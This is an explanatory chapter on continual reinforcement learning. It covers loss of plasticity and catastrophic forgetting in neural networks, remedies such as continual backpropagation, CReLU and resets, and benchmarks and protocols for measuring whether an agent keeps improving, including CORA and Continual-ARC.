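p(task | history) ∝ p(history | task) × p(task)

Here p(task) is how common the task was in training. If p(task) is zero, the left side is zero too, whatever the agent observes. Suppose an agent has trained only on doors that open with one key, and meets a door that needs two keys at once. It will try each key in turn and then run out of possibilities. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) makes this argument for in-context learning in general, but adds that an agent may still succeed if it can break the unfamiliar task into familiar ones. Fetching the red key, fetching the blue key and opening a door could each be familiar, although errors add up over the steps.

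Real networks don't follow this ideal exactly. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports that they can sometimes handle tasks from outside the training distribution, but that training on many similar tasks can produce a specialised solution that doesn't work on other tasks. In *VLRLA* (2026), in-context reinforcement learning raised a robot-control model's success rate by 17.6 percentage points on the six training tasks and by 7.3 on six new ones. DeepMind's AdA usually did better when its first trial included a demonstration, but human demonstrations couldn't overcome the limits of its training tasks.

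Recombination can still lead to real discoveries, as it did when one of the island agents threw a block while jumping.

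## Keeping a neural network able to learn

Some new skills can't be built by combining old ones, so an agent has to change its weights to learn them. Over a long lifetime, the network may forget earlier tasks. It may also have *loss of plasticity*, meaning it learns new tasks more slowly than it once did or can't learn them at all.

Suppose an agent masters its first maze in 1,000 episodes and then spends a long time on other games. If it fails when it returns to the maze but masters it again in 1,000 episodes, it has forgotten the maze but kept its plasticity. If it still wins in the old maze but needs 10,000 episodes to master a new one of the same difficulty, it has remembered the old maze but lost plasticity. Either problem is easy to avoid if the other is ignored. Resetting the weights before every game preserves plasticity but erases the agent's skills, and freezing the weights preserves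 those skills but ends learning.

### Overfitting to early experience

Many reinforcement-learning programs keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that they sample for each weight update. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an agent learns too much from its first few examples. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and continued training as usual. After almost a million more steps, the robot still hadn't recovered.

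People don't train robots that way in practice, but an agent with nine updates per step instead of the usual one also did badly. When Nikishin and colleagues gave that agent's stored experience to an untrained copy, the copy learned quickly, so the experience was good enough but the old network could no longer learn from it.

Their remedy was to reset the last layers of the network at regular intervals, or every layer if the network was small, and keep the replay buffer. On 26 Atari games, this raised a standard summary score from 0.38 to 0.48. On robot-control tasks, it raised one algorithm's score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly. When they emptied the buffer as well, the agents did much worse.

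### Atari games in rotation

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing program based on Q-learning. Rainbow played five or ten games in a fixed rotation, for 20 million frames each time it played a game. Some experiments ran for 50 days and 2 billion frames.

Rainbow usually did well on its first visit to a game and worse on each later one, until it stopped improving. Forgetting can't explain this, because an agent that had completely forgotten the game but kept its plasticity would do as well as on its first visit. By the tenth visit to the game Alien, Rainbow's weights were changing only 20% as much as on the first, although its errors were still large. The weights of an agent that played only Alien were still changing 75% as much. In the later layers of Rainbow's network, fewer than 1% of the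 units were still active.

The similarity between tasks also mattered. When Rainbow rotated among versions of one game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout, but in Freeway it did better on later visits than on earlier ones. Abbas and colleagues could run each experiment only five times, so they present the results as showing only that such failures can happen.

### Thousands of tasks and a walking robot

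Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used much longer sequences of tasks. In one experiment, a network had to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it did no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

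They also used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, changing the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps. The robot did well until the first change and got worse with each one after that. When they kept the friction constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Training on a single unchanging task can therefore destroy plasticity in reinforcement learning, because the agent's changing behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from.

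### What goes wrong inside the network

**Inactive units.** A ReLU, the usual unit in a neural network, outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Suppose the weighted sum is at most 3, and training on one game has lowered the constant to −5. Then z never rises above −2, and the output is always zero. The gradient for the unit's incoming weights is also zero, so training no longer changes them. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 tasks made by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits, and up to a quarter of the units became inactive in this way.

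**Growing weights.** In the same experiment, the average size of the weights rose steadily. Large weights can make the error change steeply in some directions and barely at all in others, so no single step size works well.

*SingularClip* (2026) describes another effect, in networks that rescale their internal signals. There, multiplying certain weights θ by a constant c leaves the output unchanged:

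f(x; cθ) = f(x; θ)

The gradient at cθ is therefore 1/c times the gradient at θ. If the weights double, the gradient is half as large and an ordinary update is half as long. Because the weights are also twice as large, they move only a quarter as far relative to their size. Learning slows down even though the learning rate stays the same.

**Fewer dimensions.** A layer with 500 units can in principle describe its input in 500 independent ways, but after long training many units carry nearly the same information. Dohare and colleagues measure this with the *effective rank*:

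erank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the layer's output that lies along the k-th independent direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.2. A rank this low may be enough for the current game, but the next game might depend on a feature that the network no longer represents, such as the colour of a key.

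**Moving targets.** Q-learning trains the network to predict the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, which the network also estimates. Suppose the next reward is 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the estimate for the next situation rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the agent improves, the target for the present one rises from about 0.10 to 0.89, although the environment hasn't changed. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that training on large target values makes it harder for a network to adapt later, even when other safeguards are in place. Adam, a common optimizer, can make sudden changes worse because it scales its steps using averages of past gradients, which are out of date when the task has just changed.

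In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), a network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 abrupt changes of task. Making the changes gradual largely prevented this. But Dohare and colleagues also found loss of plasticity in a problem where the inputs changed slowly, so a smooth curriculum may help but not be enough.

None of these causes explains every case. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) gives counterexamples to several. One network lost plasticity after its weights had stopped growing, and a linear network kept its plasticity as its weights grew seemingly without limit. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* argues that several mechanisms act independently, so a remedy for one can leave the others in place.

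### Restoring plasticity

*Continual backpropagation*, which Dohare and colleagues developed, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training. At every step, it does the following:

1. Update all the weights as usual.
2. Update each unit's utility u, a running average of how much it contributes to the next layer: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |output| × Σ|outgoing weights|.
3. When a replacement is due, find the unit with the lowest utility among those above a minimum age.
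4. Give this unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

Because the outgoing weights start at zero, the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. The minimum age gives it time to become useful before it can be replaced. In one experiment, the replacement rate was 1 in 100,000 units per step, so a layer of 512 units replaced one about every 200 steps.

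The walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps with this method. It requires some extra bookkeeping and adds more settings to tune. In reinforcement learning, Dohare and colleagues report results only for the method combined with a slight pull on the weights towards zero, because the method alone was very sensitive to its settings.

L2 regularisation adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the training loss, which pulls the weights towards zero. A variant, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², pulls them towards their initial values θ₀, from which the network was able to learn. L2 regularisation maintained plasticity over 5,000 image tasks, but in the walking robot it made the weights so small that the agent couldn't stick to good behaviour. Both penalties also pull weights that store old skills away from their learned values. *Shrink and Perturb* combines L2 regularisation with small random changes to the weights. These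 changes can revive dead units, but the method works only if they are about the right size.

*Layer normalisation* shifts and rescales the signals entering a layer's units to a fixed average and spread, so the units can't all drift below zero together. It takes little computation, but it can cause the shrinking updates that *SingularClip* describes. In one network from *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, normalisation failed over long training on its own but succeeded with L2. Combining remedies doesn't always help, though. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026), simulated robots trained with noisy observations did worse with resets plus layer normalisation than with resets alone at every noise level.

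Abbas and colleagues changed the activation function to CReLU, which outputs both max(0, z) and max(0, −z), so one of the two is positive unless z is zero. With CReLU, Rainbow maintained or improved its performance on all five games over repeated visits. CReLU doubles the number of outputs, so either the next layer needs more weights or the designer has to use fewer units.

The most drastic remedy is to replace the network with a fresh one. Nikishin's resets train the new network on stored experience, and XLand trained each new generation to imitate the previous best agent. Storing experience takes memory, and imitation takes extra training. A reset agent also performs badly for a while, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous in a household robot. Retraining a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, according to Dohare and colleagues.

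### Protecting old skills

These remedies don't prevent forgetting. With CReLU, Rainbow learned each game as well as before, but it had to start over on every visit. Its replay buffer held only 1 million frames, and 80 million frames passed between visits to the same game in the five-game rotation, so none of the old experience remained.

Replay can protect an old skill only while the buffer still holds some experience of it. The designer can reserve space for each old task and mix its stored examples into every update, but storage and replay time then grow with the number of tasks unless each task gets a smaller share.

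Another approach is to penalise changes to the weights that matter for old tasks:

L = L_new + λ Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Ωᵢ is its importance. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total loss if its importance is 10, but only 0.001 if its importance is 0.1. The two best-known versions calculate Ω differently. *Elastic weight consolidation* estimates how strongly the network's outputs depend on each weight, while *synaptic intelligence* builds up its estimate during training. Both must store an importance and an old value for every weight. As more weights become important to old tasks, fewer remain free to change, so preventing forgetting reduces the network's plasticity.

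In *ProgAgent*, Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026) combine synaptic intelligence with replay of a small selection of past experience. They report less forgetting on robot tasks than with either method alone, but their agent also learns from a different reward, which may explain part of the difference.

### RL's Razor

How much a network forgets also depends on how it learns the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, then tested the models on unrelated skills. Reinforcement learning left those skills nearly unchanged. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning did similarly well on the new task but lost much more of those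 skills, most of all after training on mathematics.

The amount of forgetting followed the *KL divergence* between the original policy π₀ and the new policy π on the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(a) log [π₀(a) / π(a)]

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies assign the same probability to every answer a, and it grows as they diverge. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models.

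The image task shows why the two methods differ. The network is given a handwritten digit and only has to indicate whether it is even or odd, so any even answer is correct for an even digit. Suppose the original network, given an even digit, answers "0" 59% of the time, "2" 30%, "8" 1%, and an odd digit 10%. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and strengthens the correct ones, mostly "0" and "2". If it reduces odd answers to 1% and scales up the even ones proportionally, the KL divergence is about 0.14. Supervised training might instead use the label "8" every time. A network that answers "8" 97% of the time, with 1% each for "0", "2" and odd digits, is just as accurate, but the KL divergence is about 3.6.

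Training a network on its own current answers is called *on-policy* learning. To test whether the small KL divergence from the original policy explained the reduced forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training with the correct labels closest to the network's original answers. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. A designer could therefore reduce forgetting in either method by choosing solutions close to the original policy.

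This result concerns one new task after extensive pretraining, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safe over a long lifetime. The Minecraft agent in the chapter on learning progress forgot nearly all its underground skills while it practised on the surface. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that when a language model learns from its own answers, reinforcement learning can also reduce the number of problems it can solve, because training mostly strengthens its performance on problems it already solved at the start and interferes with the rest.

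### Language models under prolonged reinforcement learning

Long reinforcement-learning runs can stall. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one run caused a sudden drop in a model's programming score, and other runs levelled off. Training became stable and effective again after the researchers cleared the optimizer's running averages and replaced the reference model, which limits how far the policy may drift. They kept the model's weights, so the network had evidently not lost the ability to learn.

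The strongest evidence for a loss of plasticity comes from Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models with 8 billion weights on one task, then on a second task, writing search queries to check factual claims. The model trained first on mathematics fell to about 0% accuracy on the second task within 40 steps and stayed there until the test ended at step 400. The model trained first on physics learned the second task, reaching 19.9% accuracy.

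Tiwari and colleagues compared this with their method, Fast-Slow Training, which alternates between updating the weights and rewriting the model's prompts. The prompts hold part of what the model learns about a task, so the weights change less. After mathematics, a model trained this way learned the second task nearly as well as one with no earlier training. After physics, it reached 24.2%.

They also ran three tasks in a row for 200 steps each: search queries, predicting the output of programs, and physics. At the start of the second stage, the plain method's model predicted 18.5% of program outputs correctly. By the end of the whole run, the scores on this task were:

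| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With replay of earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 20.2% |
| With prompts rewritten once per task | 34.2% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6% |

Every method kept 44% to 46% accuracy on the first task, so forgetting didn't cause the stall. This agrees with RL's Razor and explains why replay didn't help.

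It is less clear that the networks had become unable to learn. The model trained on mathematics started from a different point than the others and followed instructions less well. A model that never gives a correct answer has nothing to learn from, even if its weights are still plastic. Program prediction came second in both task orders that Tiwari and colleagues tried, and plain reinforcement learning is slow at it even without earlier training. In a sequence of six small tasks, such as counting letters and rotating matrices, the model trained with plain reinforcement learning learned all six, though it levelled off at 80% on one where Fast-Slow Training reached 99.9%.

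Late in training, a model may also stop trying different approaches to a problem, which keeps it from discovering better ones. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) traces abrupt collapses to this loss of distinct reasoning strategies.

Earlier reward training can even make later learning faster. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical small language models on a game with two choices. One model's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same rewards regardless of what it answered. When both then learned a new task, the model that had controlled its rewards improved faster in all eight pairs. Models that had received no rewards learned about as fast as those without control, so the advantage came mainly from controlling the rewards. The first phase lasted only 64 updates, far too few to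 show the effects of prolonged training.

Three or six tasks are also few compared with the 2,000 in Dohare's experiment. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran much longer sequences in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, though with ordinary text prediction instead of reinforcement learning. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those for the vocabulary, on eight languages in rotation. After each cycle, they tested how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese.

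All the models eventually got worse at this, but the larger ones did so later. The number of language blocks before the decline began was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights and each block contained 5 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Doubling the size of the model therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, but that is an extrapolation to three times the largest size they tested. The changes were also small, mostly a few per cent or less. Models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed together from the start, so switching between tasks can't be the only cause.

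### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

According to Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with Sutton and Javed, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The experiments by Dohare and colleagues support a similar claim about plasticity, at least for the networks they tested, but they don't test forgetting. In the closest experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of image, five at a time, but kept training on the old ones because the researchers wanted to study plasticity alone. An agent can keep its plasticity and still forget every game, as Rainbow with CReLU did.

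Continual backpropagation might make forgetting worse. Suppose a unit is active only in the crates game, and the agent moves on to other games. The unit's utility then shrinks by 1% at every update. After 1,000 updates, it has fallen to about 0.004% of its former value, so the unit becomes one of the first candidates for replacement. Averaging utility over many more updates, or including stored experience from old games in the average, might protect the unit, but Dohare and colleagues don't test either.

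Under Sutton and Javed's own big world hypothesis, the world is too large for any agent to represent, so a network of fixed size can't keep everything it learns. At best, a cure could make the network forget only what it no longer needs. Checking this would require retesting it on old games that it hasn't practised since.

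## Measuring whether an agent is still improving

Retesting an agent on old games shows which skills it has kept, but not whether it is still improving. Its training score is also a poor measure of improvement, because the score can rise for a long time while the agent's abilities stay the same.

### What can pass for improvement

An agent's average score can change even when the agent doesn't, most simply because the mix of tasks has changed. Suppose an agent wins 90% of easy mazes and 30% of hard ones. If its task selector moves from an even mix to four easy mazes in five, the same agent's overall win rate rises from 60% to 78%. XLand's normalised percentiles can also shift for an unchanged agent, because they depend on the best scores known at the time.

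A language model's score can rise because a prompt helps it use what it learned in pretraining. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, general advice on playing grid puzzles and erased its memory before each puzzle. It solved 22 to 33 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles with the advice and 13 to 26 without it. The advice also reduced how often it answered before seeing an example, from 35% of puzzles to 5%. If a researcher added such advice halfway through a long run, the scores would jump without the agent having learned anything from its experience.

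Stored answers can also look like skill. An agent that records the winning moves for a maze wins whenever that maze comes back, but may fail if someone moves one wall. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an extreme example from the foundation's own test of unfamiliar video games. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying moves recorded from human players.

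Totals can also hide losses, because gains on new games can outweigh declines on old ones. Twelve RSI-Env runs each got worse on at least one benchmark, which shows why researchers need to report results for each task separately.

### Self-play that goes round in circles

In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents change as it learns. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent can keep beating its previous version without improving. Suppose version 1 always plays rock. Version 2 learns to beat it by always playing paper, version 3 beats version 2 with scissors, and version 4 beats version 3 with rock. Every version wins all its games against the one before, so a rating based only on those games would keep rising, even though version 4 plays exactly as version 1 did.

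Playing each version against all three strategies exposes the circle. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1:

| Player | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 (paper) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Version 3 (scissors) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Version 4 (rock) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Equal random mix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

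The random player is the only one that no opponent can exploit. Its worst result distinguishes it from the other players, but its average doesn't. The random player's entries are averages over many games.

In richer games, an agent can make progress while still cycling through the same weaknesses. A Go program, for example, may get better at reading positions while it exchanges one strategic weakness for another. Researchers can check for this by playing each new version against a fixed set of older ones and by training a separate opponent to beat it. The second test is important because an agent can beat all its earlier versions and still share a weakness with them, as amateur-level strategies showed by beating copies of AlphaZero.

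### Average, forgetting and transfer

*Environments for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Chandar and colleagues, 2018) recommended that test environments keep bringing back earlier tasks, but said that few researchers had worked on how to score a lifelong agent. Average performance, forgetting, and transfer to later tasks have since become common measures. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning, defines forgetting and transfer precisely, and plots a separate performance curve for each task instead of using a single average.

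They pause training at regular intervals and have the agent play ten episodes of every task in the sequence, including those it hasn't practised yet. For an agent that learns a maze, then a game with keys, then one with crates, the success rates might be:

| Stage | Maze | Keys | Crates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| After the maze | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
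| After the keys | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After the crates | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The average rises at every stage, although the agent has lost almost half its skill in the maze. CORA's forgetting score captures this loss. For an old task i and a later task j, it is

F(i, j) = 10 × (best earlier score on i − score on i after training on j) / (best score on i)

After the agent trains on the crates, the maze has a forgetting score of 10 × (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.90 ≈ 4.4, and the keys have a score of 0. Forgetting is always measured from the best earlier performance, so the 4.4 includes the drop while the agent was learning the keys. A negative score would mean that later training had improved the old skill.

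For a task i that the agent hasn't practised yet, the transfer score is

Z(i, j) = 10 × (score on i after training on j − score on i before any training) / (best score on i)

Learning the maze raised the keys score from 0.00 to 0.20, so transfer to the keys is 10 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 2.5. Transfer to the crates is 0 after the maze and about 2.2 after the keys.

This kind of transfer is "zero-shot", meaning that it is measured before the agent practices the new game. It therefore misses an agent that starts at zero but learns unusually fast. Detecting faster learning requires a comparison with a separate agent trained on the new game from scratch, which Powers and colleagues left out because it would roughly double the computation. Without that comparison, the table also can't show a loss of plasticity.

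The forgetting score should be read alongside the performance curves, because an agent can score low on forgetting if it never learned a task. In a sequence of six Procgen video games, CLEAR, a method that replays stored experience, had the lowest forgetting score of the five methods, at 0.7, but it never learned one game that the other methods did. On 15 navigation tasks from the dungeon game NetHack, CLEAR had a lower forgetting score than ordinary training (0.9 versus 2.8), but also a lower transfer score (3.1 versus 4.3).

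### Counting new environments that the system solves

CORA's measures need a list of tasks that researchers fix in advance. A system that invents its own tasks has no such list, so Wang and colleagues proposed a different measure for Enhanced POET. ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, goes up by one when an obstacle course meets two conditions:

1. When POET creates it, the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers that the run has produced so far, including archived ones.
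2. The system eventually solves it.

The first condition excludes courses that an old walker can already cross, even if current walkers have forgotten how, and the second excludes impossible courses. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds of the algorithm as new courses ran out. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising after 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after the first 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to solve.

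The count can rise without any agent becoming more capable. If 40 walkers each master one new course, the count rises by 40, even if none can cross a second. This is a concern in Enhanced POET, where walkers tended to specialise. The count also never falls when a walker loses a skill, and a trivial variation adds as much to it as a major advance, provided both pass the difficulty check.

Wang and colleagues have separate evidence that the courses got harder. They chose 15 difficult courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs and tried to solve them with standard algorithms, with as much computation as POET had used on each. They also tried a hand-made curriculum that started with flat ground and raised the terrain to its full height in steps of 2%. Both approaches could solve early courses but did much worse than POET on middle and late ones. To find out whether a single agent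 was improving, they would also have to run each walker on all the earlier courses and track how many the best one could cross.

### How Continual-ARC separates learning from ability

Continual-ARC (November 2026) measures what one system gains from its own experience. It uses puzzles from ARC, a series of reasoning tests that François Chollet began in 2019. Each task has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, such as "extend every line to the edge". The solver must work out the rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid.

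In the main version, a learner works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. New rules arrive throughout the first half, and each rule appears eight times. The learner usually sees a rule a few times in quick succession, then not again for a while. Half the gaps between appearances are five puzzles or shorter, but the longest is 141. Each appearance uses a new grid, so the learner can't reuse an old answer. A code identifies the rule in each puzzle, because recognising a rule is a different skill from remembering it.

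The learner may request up to eight worked examples and submit up to eight wrong answers. The charge for a puzzle is

c = wrong answers + examples requested, if the learner solves it
c = 16, if it doesn't

Failure costs the full 16 however few examples the learner requested, so giving up is never cheaper than asking for help.

After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze the learner and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. The *seen* test has four new grids for each of the 25 rules. The *held-out* test has 100 rules that weren't in the stream. Nothing the learner learns on one test puzzle carries over to the next.

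The charges still reflect what the learner could do at the start. To remove this, the same system plays everything again as a *reset*, with its notes wiped and its original weights restored before every puzzle. If U is the learner's average charge over the 200 puzzles, U₀ the reset's, and U* the charge with perfect memory, the share learned is

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

Perfect memory means paying what the reset pays on the first visit to each rule and nothing on later visits. L is 0 if experience saved nothing and 1 if the learner solved every returning task for free. On each of the two tests, perfect performance would cost nothing, so the share saved is simply

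S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

Suppose a reset learner incurs a penalty of 8 on every puzzle in the stream. A learner with perfect memory would incur 8 on the first of eight visits to a puzzle and 0 on the other seven, an average of 1. If the real learner averages 4.5, then L = (8 − 4.5) / (8 − 1) = 0.5. On the seen test, the reset learner's penalty might be 8 and the real learner's 2, so S = 0.75. On the held-out test, the penalties might be 10 and 9, so S = 0.1. The real learner has remembered a great deal but has become only slightly better at new puzzles.

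The simpler comparison, between early and later visits, would reward a learner for starting badly. It would also be skewed if later puzzles were harder or easier, and in this stream they were harder. Models that kept no information between puzzles were charged more on return visits than on first visits, by 3% to 16% of the maximum charge.

The reset can mislead too. A learner could look good by playing badly whenever its memory was empty. S is also the same whether spending falls from 2% of the budget to 1% or from 100% to 50%. Lenton and colleagues therefore publish the actual charges and success rates alongside the shares, and compare the reset with the plain model.

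### Notes, programs and weights

Lenton and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B and a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash. In most runs, the model's weights stayed fixed and it worked in a harness called prime-agent, where it could write code and save notes. They compared this setup with two simpler kinds of memory. One stored the examples the model had obtained, and the other stored one tested program for each rule.

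| Model and method | L | S, seen rules | S, unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, own notes | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, stored examples | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, stored programs | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, trained weights | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GLM, own notes | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GLM, stored examples | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| GLM, stored programs | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| GLM, told to save and reuse programs | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

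Stored programs worked well for familiar rules but saved almost nothing on new ones. GLM's own notes saved a small amount on new rules, 0.08 across three runs combined. Only training the weights had a large effect on new rules, with a saving of 0.29 for Qwen (95% interval 0.23 to 0.35).

GLM's notes often didn't help because the harness didn't show them. The model had written down all 25 rules, but the harness displayed at most six notes at the start of each puzzle and chose them before the model knew which rule it would face. The right note appeared on only 40 of the 154 return visits where one existed. GLM used 10.6% of its budget on those 40 visits, compared with 23.7% on the others.

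Qwen's training depended on a teacher model, GLM. As Qwen played, GLM wrote the reply it would have given in about 21,000 of the situations Qwen met. Training then adjusted a set of added weights so that Qwen imitated these replies. GLM also had advice on how to play that Qwen never saw directly. When Lenton and colleagues instead tried a policy gradient that used only wins and losses, learning stalled after a few early wins. The main result therefore shows that a general skill can be stored in the weights, but not that Qwen could have discovered it alone.

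The teacher's help doesn't fully explain the advantage over notes, because GLM also wrote notes and programs for Qwen. When the researchers put all of these into each of Qwen's prompts, Qwen saved 0.64 on seen rules but only 0.02 on unseen ones. The teacher's advice alone, without training, saved 0.09 on unseen rules.

Part of the 0.29 came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen tasks in the harness and 31 in a simple loop without tools. After training, it solved 47 to 52 in the harness, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves. More varied experience, with 50 rules from two simulated users, raised the saving on unseen rules to 0.40.

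No method showed measurable forgetting, but the test was easy because each round of weight training drew on every game played so far and the stream was short. Even so, learning had nearly stopped by the second half of the stream. Only 10 of the last 100 rounds of training with one user changed Qwen's weights, because further training no longer improved its predictions on held-out games. A positive L therefore shows that a system learned something during the stream, but not that it was still learning at the end.

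### When models outgrow a test

A fixed test caps the score, just as a finite set of actions caps the bit-equivalent. ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly models can approach the maximum score. Players face unfamiliar games on a 64-by-64 grid without being told the rules or the goal. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a small allowance for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

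When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 also rose, with the winning score in its annual competition going from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

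The rise from 0.50% to 70.3% is strong evidence that newer models handle unfamiliar games far better than older ones. But the scores come from different, separately trained models, so the rise doesn't show one agent improving over its lifetime. The gap between 70.3% and 100% for the same model comes from the setup around it, called a harness. A harness can also help with some games and not others. In early tests, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0.0% on another.

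ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a game, because a model has to discover the rules as it plays. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-6 Astra tracking objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. The score does not show whether a model would learn its hundredth game faster than its first, or still remember the first afterwards.

Lenton and colleagues tried something closer to this with fresh levels of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8% of levels without a harness and 65.8% with the prime-agent harness. It still solved 65.8% when they wiped prime-agent's memory before every level, so the harness's gain did not come from anything the agent kept from earlier levels.

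A test can't measure further progress once a model scores 100%. Even before then, developers may train on similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation found signs that this had happened with its earlier puzzles. It gave Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, and the model's reasoning used the colour that ARC assigns to each number.

### A minimal protocol

Designers who want to know whether an agent is still improving at a growing collection of games need at least five things:

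1. **Frozen tests.** At regular intervals, they copy the agent, stop the copy from learning between test games, and test it. They also keep the old copies and run them on each new test, so that an easier test raises every copy's score. In competitive games, the opponents stay fixed too.
2. **Reset controls.** The same system takes each test with its notes wiped and its original weights restored. The difference shows what experience added. For a language model, they also test the plain model without a harness, in case the reset is unusually weak.
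3. **Returning tasks.** Old games come back after short and long gaps, with new layouts each time. The designers report a separate score for each game, so that gains in one can't hide losses in another.
4. **Unseen tasks.** Each test includes games that the agent has never practised, drawn from a reserve that the designers don't reuse for training. To check plasticity, they also let one copy practise a few of these games and compare its learning speed with that of an untrained agent.
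5. **Equal budgets.** Every system gets the same number of attempts and hints, and the designers report computing time and any help from people or stronger models. Qwen's weight training took 263 hours of graphics-processor time, which Continual-ARC's charges don't include.

The fifth is hard to apply strictly when one system learns through notes and another through its weights. Lenton and colleagues record computation but don't include it in the score, because they don't know how many words of prompt should count as one weight update.

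A single round of tests can show that an agent has learned, but not that it is still learning. For that, a later copy has to do better than an earlier one on the same unseen games, or learn them faster. If the earlier copy wins about half its games, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five percentage points requires about 1,600 games per copy. With only 100 games per copy, the difference between the two win rates has a margin of error of about 14 points.
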